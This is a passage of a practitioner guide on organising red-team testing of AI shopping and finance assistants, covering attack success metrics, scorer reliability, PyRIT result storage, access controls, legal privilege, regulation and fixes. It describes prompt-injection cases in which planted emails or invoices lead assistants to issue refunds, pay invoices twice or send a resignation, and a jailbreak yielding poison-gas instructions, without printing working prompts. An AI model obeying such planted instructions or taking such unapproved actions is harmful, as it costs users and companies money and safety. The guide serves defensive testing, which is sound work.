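If Parcel's testers report an attack success rate of 70 percent and Satchel's report 35 percent, a manager with one repair budget might conclude that Parcel is twice as vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues say such a comparison is valid only if both figures estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each figure measures its quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival after a new treatment with three-year survival after the old one. A larger sample would not correct that mismatch.

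The two teams may be counting different things. Satchel's figure is the share of *attempts* at a single goal that worked. Published rates usually give the share of *goals* that an attacker reached at least once, however many tries it took. A goal might be a particular harmful request. If Parcel's testers tried each of 20 goals ten times and reached 14 of them at least once, they would report 70 percent even if most of their attempts failed.

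The average failure rate over single tries also does not show how many goals an attacker can reach by trying repeatedly. Suppose two products each fail on 20 percent of single tries. In the first, attacks on one goal in five always succeed and attacks on the rest never do, so an attacker who makes 49 tries at each goal still reaches only 20 percent of them. In the second, every try at any goal has a 20 percent chance of success, so the same attacker can expect to reach more than 99.99 percent of them.

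Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to work at higher temperatures, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. A record should therefore give the number of attempts and successes for each request, along with the temperature.

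How an attack searches for a working prompt also matters. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewords the request beat a method based on nested fiction by 32 percentage points, but the rewording method could use up to 25 responses per request, while the fiction method could use only one. When both could use at most five, the fiction method won by 50 percentage points. The change also cut the rewording method from five parallel searches to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

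Using different prompt sets can also make a comparison misleading, especially if some of the prompts are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 prompts that were all supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Models answered between 31 and 52 percent of them without any jailbreak, but some of the prompts were not clearly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten political prompts, the team judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A company's own teams could easily make this mistake. If Parcel's testers count every rude reply as a failure and Satchel's count only dangerous links, Parcel will look worse even if it is just as safe.

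These problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not enough. If the retailer needs to rank Parcel against Satchel, one team should run the same kinds of attack on both, with the same goals and number of tries, and score all the outputs the same way. Often it doesn't need a ranking. For example, Ledger's developers can act on the Satchel finding without knowing whether Satchel is better or worse than Parcel.

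### How much depends on the scorer

Changing only the scorer can turn a very successful attack into a failed one. Nguyen and colleagues scored their results in three ways. Under the simplest, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, translating harmful requests into less widely used languages worked 96 percent of the time, the highest rate of the eight methods. Under a trained classifier, the rate was 62.7 percent. Under a language model that judged whether the reply was specific and convincing, it was 2.7 percent, the lowest of the eight. When the team read the final replies from one of the models, 31 of the 50 had merely translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than the language model on the nested-fiction method, scoring it at zero where the language model scored it at 37 percent.

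Much of the disagreement arises because studies define success differently. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list studies that look for a breach of a company's policy, a harmful tone, a direct answer or the absence of a refusal. They use a stricter definition, under which the model has to understand the harmful request and answer it completely. They had people label 330 replies, excluding obvious refusals, by that standard and tested eight existing scoring methods on them.

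By the published figures, 73 of the 330 replies, or 22 percent, showed a successful attack. One method, which combines a list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, labeled every attack a failure. It would have reported a success rate of 0 percent, yet its accuracy was 78 percent because most of the attacks had failed. Another method caught 72 of the 73 successes but also flagged 233 replies to failed attacks, so it would have reported a success rate of 92 percent. Besides a scorer's accuracy, the tester should therefore record how many real model failures the scorer missed and how many acceptable outputs it flagged.

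The JailMeter scorer was right 97 percent of the time. It breaks a reply into pieces, keeps those that bear on the original request, and then judges whether they answer it. Without the filtering, the same judging step was right 88 percent of the time, so irrelevant text caused many of the errors. The comparison with other methods somewhat favours JailMeter, because the human labels follow its own definition and some of the other methods were built to detect something else. A team that picks a scorer from a published tool faces the same problem, because the tool's definition of success may not match the harm the team is worried about.

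A scorer that does well in one test may also do badly in the next. Llama Guard was far too lenient on the JailMeter replies, yet in *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several turns of conversation, it marked many harmless answers as unsafe. For two of the models in the same study, two newer scorers gave success rates that differed by about 30 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how scorers perform when the attack, the model or the data changes. Language models that judge adversarial tests do only slightly better on average than a coin flip, according to the summary of that result in *The Great Pretender* (2026). In *ShallowDefend* (2026), however, every pair of scorers agreed more often than chance, although only moderately, so the paper reports its results under several of them.

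Where possible, testers should choose a criterion that needs no interpretation. They can use a simple rule to check whether Satchel's summary contains the planted link, or whether Ledger made the payment. No such rule exists for identifying a callous reply to a grieving customer, so the team needs a written standard, a scorer tested on that product's own outputs, and people who read a sample of the results. If a better scorer comes out later, the team can rescore the saved replies, even if the supplier has withdrawn the model that produced them.

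## Building the shared repository

Testers can rescore old replies only if the company kept them and testers can find them. After a year of testing, the retailer might have tens of thousands of exchanges with its assistants, a few hundred prompts worth reusing, and about forty lessons that developers ought to read. Different people need each kind of record, so the retailer should store the three kinds separately, with links between them.

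### Logs, prompt sets and lessons

Raw test logs contain every prompt and reply, with settings and scores, including failed attempts. Testers use them to check a count, rescore old replies or work out what changed between two runs, but hardly anyone else reads them. Nobody should edit a log except to correct a mistake, because it is the evidence for everything else in the repository.

Reusable prompt sets are much smaller. A tester picks out attacks that worked or nearly worked, removes details specific to Parcel, and files the edited attacks for use against other products. Testers and automated test software are the main users. A prompt set needs regular editing because attacks go out of date and products change.

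Written lessons are for the people who build products. The lesson about Parcel's refunds might take half a page. It would explain that Parcel followed instructions in a customer's email, that requiring an employee's approval stopped the refunds, and that any assistant that reads outside documents and can spend money probably needs the same step. Ledger's developers can act on that without seeing any prompts. The lesson can also help the people who run the shared email filter and a manager deciding which product to test next.

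If the repository mixes prompts, logged conversations and lessons without distinguishing them, a developer who searches for "refund" gets forty nearly identical exchanges. But a tester who has only the lesson can't rerun the attack. Each lesson should therefore list the prompts and logged conversations it is based on.

### What PyRIT stores

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit, has a database called "memory". According to Microsoft's *Azure SQL Memory*, PyRIT automatically writes most requests, replies and scores to it. Microsoft's documentation from before version 1.0 lists six tables in the database.

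| Table | What it holds | Example from Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Each part of a conversation, in order | The planted email and Parcel's reply |
| Scores | The verdict, the reason for it and the scorer | "True", because Parcel issued the refund |
| Seed prompts | Reusable prompts, templates and goals | A template for an email with hidden instructions |
| Attack results | The goal, the method, the number of turns and the outcome | Success after one turn |
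| Scenario results | Details of a planned run of attacks | The full test before Parcel's release |
| Embeddings | Numbers that represent the meaning of a text | A way to match "refund" with "money back" |

If the software alters a prompt before sending it, for instance by translating it, the table of prompts and responses keeps both versions, so a reader can see what the tester wrote and what the product received. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. PyRIT makes them only for text, so they would not help anyone find the attack in which Parcel's instructions were in a picture.

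PyRIT also computes a fingerprint of each test set-up, a short code that changes when the configuration does. According to Microsoft's *memory data types*, one version of the fingerprint ignores details such as the model's web address but includes settings such as temperature. Testers can use it to group runs that had the same set-up on different servers. It can't reveal a change that PyRIT doesn't know about, such as a supplier putting a new model behind an old name.

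The same limit applies to products. If testers attack Parcel through its web page, PyRIT records their messages and Parcel's replies, but it cannot record the system prompt or the filters inside Parcel. Testers have to add the release number themselves so that anyone can look up which prompt and filters that release used.

They can do this with labels, which are free-form tags on a test. Microsoft's examples are the operation, the operator (the tester who ran it) and the harm category, but a team can add others. If testers label the same attack differently, a search for one label misses the tests filed under another. Before the first test, the retailer should agree on a short list of permitted values, such as the ATLAS numbers for attack techniques, because relabelling a year of results is tedious.

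None of the six tables is meant for the weakness, the fix, the person responsible or the retest date. A team could put these in labels or notes, but they would be hard to read there. A system that developers already use is a better place for the written lessons, and each lesson can list the IDs of the relevant PyRIT conversations.

DefectDojo, a tool for tracking security flaws, can import PyRIT's results. According to DefectDojo's *PyRIT* page, each attack result becomes one finding, with its outcome, number of turns, scorer's verdict and conversation number. This preserves the link to the evidence, but it can produce far too many entries. If the Satchel tester ran each of her 40 attempts as a separate attack, the import would create 40 findings for what a developer would call one problem, and someone would still have to group them and write the lesson.

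### How a second team would search it

Suppose Ledger's testers have a week before launch and want to know what has already gone wrong in similar products. They could first use PyRIT to list every label in use and learn what Parcel's testers called their attacks. They could then search for all attack results with the outcome "success" and the label for hidden instructions. Microsoft documents filters for both, and for the attack method, the harm category and how the software altered the prompt.

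Each result links to a conversation, which the testers should read along with its score and the scorer's reasons, because some "successes" may be scoring mistakes. The testers should then run the same search for failures, since an attack on Parcel may have failed only because of a filter that Ledger doesn't have. PyRIT also has an "undetermined" outcome, and those results are worth reading if there are only a few. A separate search finds earlier test runs by model name, which is useful if Ledger and Parcel rent the same model.

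Ledger's testers now need attacks. PyRIT stores an attack's goal separately from its technique, which could serve many goals. The testers can therefore keep the technique that worked on Parcel and change the goal from getting a refund to getting an invoice paid twice. They still have to turn the email into a convincing invoice.

Searching by label will miss some results, especially if the earlier testers chose unusual labels. Embeddings can help, since a description of a fake invoice should be fairly close in meaning to one of a fake delivery notice. The team may have to write the comparison step itself, because the function Microsoft documents only returns all the stored embeddings.

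A search can also return nothing when matching records exist. If PyRIT hits an error while retrieving prompts, it logs the error and returns an empty list, just as it would if there were no matches. Inconsistent names can hide records too; Microsoft warns that a search for prompts by "Adam Jones" may miss those filed under "A. Jones". Ledger's testers should first search for a finding they know exists, such as Parcel's refund failure, and trust an empty result only if that search finds it.

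Most developers will not write database queries, so if the company uses a central database, the red team can save its most useful searches for others to run and export the results as a spreadsheet. PyRIT also has a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, for reviewing results in a browser, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on the Python Package Index.

### Two ways to share the data

Microsoft's *Working with Memory Manually* describes two ways for PyRIT users to share prompts and scores. They can all connect to a central database on Azure SQL, Microsoft's cloud database service, or each tester can keep a local SQLite database file and exchange data by exporting and importing it.

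With a central database, Ledger's testers see Parcel's results as soon as PyRIT records them, and when someone corrects a score, every team sees the correction. The company has to pay for the service and decide who may log in. It also needs backups, because PyRIT includes a function that deletes and recreates every table. The function is useful on a laptop, but running it on the shared database would erase all six teams' results.

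Local files are simpler to start with and suit an outside contractor who shouldn't see the rest of the repository. A tester can export part of the data, such as one operation or one month. But an exported file doesn't update, so if Parcel's testers find next week that their scorer was wrong, Ledger's copy will still have the old scores. Images and sound are in a separate folder, which the sender must also copy, or Ledger's testers will get records that point to files they don't have.

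PyRIT can also keep everything in temporary memory, which it clears when the program ends. According to *Memory*, a page in Microsoft's older documentation, most of PyRIT's example notebooks use this mode by default. A new tester who copies an example to attack Parcel may therefore have no results left to share. Whoever sets up PyRIT for a company should change the default before giving it to testers.

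It is safer to correct entries in the database than in a spreadsheet. Microsoft allows both, but warns that entries edited in Excel and imported again sometimes don't match the right records.

Local files are enough for a firm with three products and one tester, as long as the tester backs them up. Once several teams test at the same time, a central database is worth the effort, partly because the software changes.

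### How version 1.0 could strand old findings

A database's schema is the plan for its tables, their columns and how the tables connect. When developers change the schema, somebody has to convert the existing data to fit, which is called a migration.

PyRIT 1.0 came out on 24 July 2026. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's review that cites the release notes, reports that version 1.0 changed the memory schema, so stored results from earlier versions need migrating. Microsoft supplied instructions for the migration. The release also renamed some basic concepts, such as "strategies", which became "techniques", and removed the code that had kept older scripts working. Two further updates had followed by the time the package page listed version 1.2.1.

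According to Microsoft's documentation from before version 1.0, PyRIT checks its database schema each time it starts and applies any missing changes. If a change fails halfway, the database returns to its previous state. When an older database has no version number, PyRIT compares its tables with the ones it expects and stops with an error if they don't match, to avoid corrupting the data.

Imagine that Parcel's first tester saved a local file to a shared drive in early 2025 and then left the company. Ledger's tester installs the current PyRIT and gets an error when opening the file. A patient engineer could still recover the findings by installing the old version or reading the file with a general database tool. But with a week to go before launch, Ledger's tester will probably give up and start from scratch.

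A schema change can also hide part of a record without producing an error to alert the tester. Mastra, a framework for building AI applications, renamed a column in its table of scores, and users who skipped the migration kept their old scores but lost access to the context stored with them. A tester looking at those scores could easily assume that nobody had recorded the context.

Changes in meaning are even harder to repair. Microsoft's *Releases* page explains that PyRIT once used the same type of record for prompts and prompt templates, which blurred the difference between a prompt and an objective. Version 0.10.0 began to separate them. "Make the assistant issue a refund" is an objective, while the email that gets it to do so is a prompt. Software can move an old record to a new table, but a person may have to read it to decide whether it is a prompt or an objective.

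The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by migrating a copy first. Before the upgrade, someone counts the records and runs a few searches with known results, such as the one for Parcel's refund failure. They repeat both on the migrated copy and upgrade the real database only if the results match. With a central database, they do this once instead of repeating it for twelve local files, some of which may have been forgotten. The written lessons should also be kept as ordinary documents that people can read without PyRIT. A company starting now should begin with version 1, as Rubinlake recommends.

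### Other tools and public collections

Microsoft also offers a hosted service based on PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced it in April 2025 as part of the company's cloud platform for AI developers, and in November Microsoft (2025) extended it to agents. The service runs PyRIT's attacks and reports an attack success rate. This suits a product team that has no red teamers of its own, but teams need more than a success rate to learn from a failure. Before relying on the service as a repository, the retailer should find out how long it keeps individual conversations and whether testers can export them.

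Some teams may prefer other open-source tools, such as garak, promptfoo or the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Each saves results in its own format. Unless a company that allows several tools converts their results to a common format, a search of one store will miss findings in the others. Teams can transfer attacks between tools more easily than results. For example, Rubinlake notes that PyRIT 1.0 added techniques its developers had adapted from garak.

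The retailer can use public collections to get ideas for tests and to check whether it has overlooked a whole type of failure. MITRE's ATLAS, the source of the catalogue numbers in the Satchel record, describes attack techniques. The AI Vulnerability Database catalogues flaws in AI systems, and the AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm they have caused. The retailer still needs its own repository because these collections don't contain Parcel's settings or the fix that worked.

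### What people inherit when they reuse a prompt set

Anyone who reuses a prompt set also adopts its makers' decisions about what counts as harmful. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, by Alvarado Garcia and her co-authors, draws on interviews with 12 people who had made their own prompt sets and 10 who had reused existing ones. Those who reused a set generally kept its categories of harm, and participants rarely questioned a definition once it was in place.

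One participant took most of his examples from requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. That may have been sensible for his project, but someone who used the set later would see that it had few celebrity stories without knowing why. Similarly, if Parcel's testers at the retailer ignored rude replies because they cared mainly about money, a team testing a chatbot for bereaved customers could run the testers' whole prompt set and learn nothing about rudeness, the failure that matters most for those customers.

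Several participants complained that the prompts were too similar. One participant said that BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers, has more than 100 harmful actions, but he found that most were rewordings of others. Another found that many prompts in AdvBench, a popular set for testing jailbreaks, differed only superficially. The researchers had the same problem while looking for people to interview. They stopped after the first 100 search results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, because many later results were copies of sets they had already seen.

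Labels also caused trouble. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another public set, because the labels didn't fit his understanding of copyright. The interview study calls these labelling errors, though some may be disagreements. He and another participant also found it hard to decide whether a model infringes copyright by giving a user the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. A third, who had moved abroad, was unsure how to label questions about cannabis because the law in his new country differed from the law at home.

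The interviewees were mostly academics, including 15 PhD students among the 22, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Academics have a good reason to reuse a familiar prompt set, since it lets them compare a new method fairly with older ones. A company's testers are more interested in whether their own product fails, and they can ask its developers what it is supposed to do. The interviews therefore can't show how common these problems are inside companies. But the problems aren't specific to universities. A tester who inherits 300 prompts from a colleague who has left is in much the same position as a student who downloads them.

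### Keeping the repository usable

Near-duplicates waste testing time and distort results. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains 60 rewordings of one attack and 40 other distinct attacks. Parcel blocks all 60 rewordings but fails on 20 of the other 40. The attack success rate is 20 percent if testers count prompts, but 49 percent if they count the 41 distinct attacks. Adding more rewordings of the blocked attack would make Parcel look even safer.

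PyRIT stores a hash of each prompt's content, so it can find exact copies. Changing one comma changes the hash, so finding reworded prompts takes embeddings or a human reader. Grouping reworded prompts is better than deleting them, because one wording may succeed where another fails, and the team may want the whole group when it tests a fix. For routine runs, the team can use one or two prompts from each group and report results by group.

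Test results need to be relabelled whenever the company changes what counts as a failure. If the retailer decides in March that Parcel may mention a suspicious link as long as it warns the customer, some of last year's failures become passes. The person who changes a label should keep the old one, with the date and the reason. Otherwise, a chart of failures over time will show an improvement in March that came entirely from the new rule. It also helps to have two people label a sample of prompts separately, since frequent disagreement usually means the written standard is too vague.

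Some stored tests eventually become obsolete. If Parcel loses its ability to issue refunds, the refund attack can't succeed, and running it every week costs money and adds a meaningless pass to the results. The team should retire such a test, record why, and keep it where someone can find it if the refund tool comes back. The team shouldn't retire a test just because it keeps passing, since that test may be the only warning they get when a developer removes a filter.

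The retailer should name one owner for the repository, probably in the central red team, and give that person regular time to handle labels, duplicates and migrations. Each prompt set and each lesson also needs a contact who knows the product. PyRIT requires the name of the person who added each seed prompt, which helps trace where the prompt came from, but that person may have changed jobs or never agreed to maintain it. When a contact leaves, the repository's owner should find a replacement or retire the material, and the departing contact should spend an hour explaining any labels that only they understand.

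## Who may see the findings, inside and outside the organisation

The repository's owner also has to decide who may log in. A team can't avoid a failure it has never heard of, and nobody can predict which team will need which finding. A list of approved readers, like a mailing list, leaves out teams that start work later, as Ledger's team did.

Restricting access also makes teams pay twice to discover the same failure. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the crowdworkers who produced their attacks cost at least $60,000, and that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times that. They said they published the data partly because not everyone who could use it could afford to collect it.

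### The risks of opening everything

A collection of working attacks could save a criminal months of effort, especially if some of the failures still have no fix. Before publishing, Ganguli and colleagues worried that their data might reveal flaws in systems already in use, and that someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model.

More readers mean more chances of a leak. If each person with access independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the attacks in any year, through carelessness or malice, the chance of at least one leak a year is about 2 percent with 20 readers and 86 percent with 2,000.

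Test records may also contain personal information. If Parcel puts one customer's address in another customer's email, the address is also stored in the log. Testers can avoid most of this by using invented customers, but a model may still produce an address that looks real, and somebody has to check it. Ganguli and colleagues checked one such address in a printed example. For the full data, they used an automated filter, which they warned could make mistakes.

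Some transcripts are disturbing to read. The Anthropic team had a small group of workers it knew relatively well review them, and these reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is reassuring, but it may not apply to a developer who opens a violent transcript while looking for something else, with no warning or chance to skip it.

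Most of these risks come from the prompts, replies and logs, while builders benefit mostly from the written lessons. NIST and MITRE both publicly describe the weakness behind the Parcel and Ledger failures, so criminals can read about it even if the retailer hides it from its own developers.

### Three levels of access

The retailer can therefore split each finding into parts and give each part its own level of access.

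| Level | What it holds | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Lessons, weaknesses, fixes that work, and whom to ask | Everyone who builds or buys AI products for the company |
| Restricted | Working prompts, planted documents, ordinary logs, and the list of products that may share the weakness | Testers, and the developers who are fixing that finding |
| Sealed | Material that could help someone cause serious harm outside the company | Two or three named specialists |

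The access level should depend on the worst thing a reader could do with the material, not on the severity of the failure, because a very serious failure may have a lesson that is safe for everyone to read. Each open lesson should also include a note that restricted material exists and the name of someone who can grant access, or testers in other teams won't know to ask for it.

Access rules also have to cover copies. A spreadsheet exported from the restricted level and emailed to a colleague no longer has any access controls. Every restriction also needs a deadline for answering access requests, perhaps two working days, because a tester with a week to go before launch can't wait for a committee.

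Three invented findings show where this arrangement works and where it needs adjusting.

When customers ask Parcel how long a refund takes, it tells them three days, but the policy says ten. This whole finding should be open, including the prompt, so that any team whose assistant quotes company policy can try it. Hundreds of customers type the same question every week, so restricting it protects nobody. Read literally, the table would still restrict the prompt because it reliably produces a failure. The restricted level should cover only prompts that an ordinary user would be unlikely to type by chance.

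Suppose hidden instructions in an invoice make an AI product called Ledger pay a supplier twice. The invoice belongs in the restricted level, and the lesson about requiring approval belongs in the open one. If Ledger is already live and the fix is three weeks away, any employee with a login could learn from an open lesson that names Ledger which product to exploit for money. The first warning should therefore describe the weakness without naming the product. Other teams lose very little without the name, and the red team can add it when Ledger passes its retest.

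**Dangerous chemistry.** The retailer also sells garden and cleaning products, and its assistant, Trellis, answers questions about them. A tester gets Trellis to give instructions for making a poisonous gas. The reply is dangerous as well as the prompt, so both belong in the sealed level. The specialists should move the transcript out of the ordinary log and leave a note of where it went.

The retailer may not employ anyone who can tell whether the instructions would work. Ganguli and colleagues similarly didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge replies about weapons and drugs. The retailer should report the failure to the model's provider through a secure channel and hire a specialist if it needs its own assessment.

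An open lesson about Trellis can say little more than that its safeguards failed on dangerous chemicals and that assistants using the same model need a test. The specialists can run that test for other teams and report only whether each product passed. A team whose product fails then learns that it has the problem but gets little help understanding it, and teams may have to wait for the specialists. That delay is worth accepting because a leak could injure people with no connection to the company.

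### Testing under lawyers' privilege

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If Parcel reveals a customer's address and she sues, her lawyers will ask whether testers had seen this happen before. If testers had rated the failure "high" four months earlier and no one had fixed it, their finding would be strong evidence that the company knew.

Some companies have lawyers direct sensitive tests, hoping to keep the results out of court. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A separate US rule, the work-product doctrine, gives some protection to material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither rule covers a routine test report just because someone copied it to the legal department. Privilege also does not protect the underlying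 facts, so an engineer who saw Parcel reveal an address may have to say so under oath.

In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the bank's data breach, even though outside lawyers had directed the work. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

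Privilege depends on confidentiality, so lawyers usually limit a protected report to the people who need it for the legal advice. These rarely include developers in other departments, although they may need the results. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes how the law firm's lawyers test clients' AI systems, including a shopping assistant, for outputs that might break the law. They found that replacing one component model, such as the one that writes summaries, could weaken a system's content filters even when the developers expected no effect. The firm sells this kind of testing and doesn't report how often this happened. Still, any team about to replace a component would want to know about the risk, and it would not find out from a privileged memo addressed to another department.

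It is better to treat routine red teaming as ordinary engineering and accept that its records may be disclosed in court. Lawyers can direct separate work on specific legal questions, for example after a customer threatens to sue. If that work uncovers a flaw, the lawyers and the red team can decide how engineers should reproduce it and record it in a separate factual finding that omits the legal analysis. Rules on legal privilege differ between countries, so a company that operates in several needs local advice before it relies on this separation.

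Ordinary records can also help a company defend itself, because they show what it tested and how quickly it fixed the failures. According to DLA Piper, Colorado's AI law, as it stood in June 2025, offered a defence for some violations that a company discovered through red teaming and then corrected. A company would need to produce its records to use such a defence. Testers should therefore write down what happened, how often it happened and what harm it could cause, and leave opinions about legal fault to the lawyers.

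### Records a company needs anyway

In the United States, the main guidance is AI 600-1, a July 2024 document in which NIST applies its general framework for managing AI risk to generative AI. It is voluntary for companies. According to the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST is revising the general framework, but the page still lists AI 600-1 as the profile for generative AI.

NIST suggests that companies "conduct adversarial testing at a regular cadence" and have a retention policy that preserves the history of tests and evaluations. It also suggests that they "document the instructions given to data annotators or AI red-teamers". Without those instructions, a later reader can't tell which failures the testers were never asked to look for. NIST also suggests that inventories of AI systems include known issues from internal bug tracking, which would help a developer who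 looks up a product before copying its design.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty, but only on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Article 55, which DLA Piper quotes, requires the providers' evaluations to include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

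Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, or show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of these models, not to AI systems that other companies build with them. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, also from the Commission, puts the extra documentation for these models under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. The Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

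Article 55 therefore applies to the company that supplies Parcel's model, if the model is capable enough, and not to a retailer that only rents it. The retailer should ask the supplier for a summary of its adversarial testing. A supplier with this duty can't keep its only account of the testing in a privileged file, because it has to be able to show a regulator what it did. But neither the NIST profile nor Article 55 gives another product team a right to read the records, so a company could comply with both without telling Ledger's developers about the findings.

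### What companies exchange with each other

A company that publishes its failures risks embarrassment, and its competitors share the benefit. Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that red team data contains offensive content and may reveal sensitive details about a company's systems. They also feared that people would use the nastiest examples for bad publicity. They expected the problem to grow, because more capable models could produce worse results that companies would be even less willing to discuss. Before releasing their own data, they consulted academics and people from three companies that were deploying language models, most of whom favoured release. They would have preferred to make such decisions in a neutral forum.

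The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, now provides something close to that for six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. At first it arranged briefings on work members had already published, including jailbreaks Anthropic had found, and alerted researchers at the other firms. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share more. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws in models, threats from people trying to attack or misuse them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The main concerns are weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks.

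The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, lists security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures among the things members have shared. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop datasets for testing how models handle prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with real improvements at its members, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many failures the exchange prevented. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, adds that the full agreement isn't public, which makes it hard to know how anyone would enforce it.

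Legal uncertainty still discourages sharing. In June 2026 the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies give the government voluntarily. The answer affects how much detail a company will put in a report to a government tester.

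Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, mostly exchanges money and expertise. Microsoft has given 18 university labs on six continents unrestricted gifts, which require no results and leave the labs free to choose their research. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's research, and NYU (2026) reports a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that amount, the gifts would total $450,000. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who can join its tests. They will presumably see some findings, but Microsoft has not announced a shared store that the labs or specialists could search.

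The retailer can't currently join the Forum's exchange, which wouldn't cover a wrongful refund anyway. It may benefit indirectly if its model's supplier learns of a jailbreak from another member and blocks it. For failures in refunds and invoices, it would do better to approach other retailers. It could share the lessons from its open level with them, after removing product names and having its lawyers check the text, but keep the working prompts to itself.

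## Turning findings into fixes and regression tests

Parcel will keep issuing wrongful refunds until somebody changes the product, no matter how many people can read the finding. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes two stages of testing. In exploration, testers or automated attackers look for failures. In consolidation, the team sorts the successful attacks, makes some of them reproducible and adds those to its regular tests. The repair comes between the two stages, and it can easily go wrong if the developers handle only the email in the finding and leave the underlying weakness in place.

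### Confirming the failure and finding its cause

Someone other than the original tester should first repeat the attack from the written record and read the outputs. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the scorer checked only for that phrase.

A successful fix can make nearly all of a scorer's alarms false, and a developer who doesn't know this may conclude that the fix failed. The share of alarms that are real is *tα* / (*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)), where *α* is again the true failure rate, *t* is the share of real failures that the scorer catches, and *f* is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. According to *Agentic Security*, the simple pattern-matching scorers that come with most test tools have a *t* of about 0.9 and an *f* of about 0.3. With such a scorer, 43 percent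 of alarms are real if a product fails on 20 percent of attempts, but only 3 percent are real if a fix cuts the failure rate to 1 percent.

Better scorers have the same problem to a lesser degree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked automated scorers against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that false alarms especially inflate the measured success of attacks that try many small changes to a prompt. A fix may also change how a model refuses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two kinds of scorer often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. For Parcel's refunds, the testers can avoid these errors by checking whether any money moved.

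To find the weakness, the testers change one thing at a time. They might make the hidden instructions in the email visible, or change them to request something harmless, such as a particular sign-off. If visible instructions also produce a refund, stripping out hidden text won't solve the problem. If the refund tool accepts any amount for any order, that is a second weakness that needs its own fix. A single weakness may also need two fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that after Microsoft's testers found an outdated component in the video service, the developers updated the component and isolated it from the company's network.

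Before choosing a fix, the red team should find out which other products share the weakness, because repairing a shared component is worth more when several products need it. The team can ask each product's owner whether the product reads text from outsiders and what it can do without a person's approval, then try an adapted attack on the products that seem likely to be vulnerable.

### Choosing a fix

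Retraining the model can protect every product that uses it, and the model may learn to resist wordings that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a new class of prompt injections that the company's automated attacker found against the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent's model against such attacks, gave all Atlas users the new version and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company still thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The retailer, which rents its model, would have to wait for its supplier to retrain it.

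A filter is much quicker. The retailer can install one the same day, adjust it the next day and use it for several products. But a filter has to detect an attack to stop it, so it will miss some variants and block some harmless messages.

Parcel's developers could instead redesign the system so that ordinary code must approve each refund the model proposes. The code would check that the order exists, that the refund is no larger than the payment and that the money goes back to the original card. A planted email might still fool the model, but the code would reject any refund that broke these rules. Engineers can test this code like any other software because it gives the same result for the same input. These checks wouldn't stop a customer from talking Parcel into refunding a real order that she regrets. Nobody can write such a rule for tactless replies to bereaved people, so the developers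 have to rely on training, better instructions and filters to prevent those.

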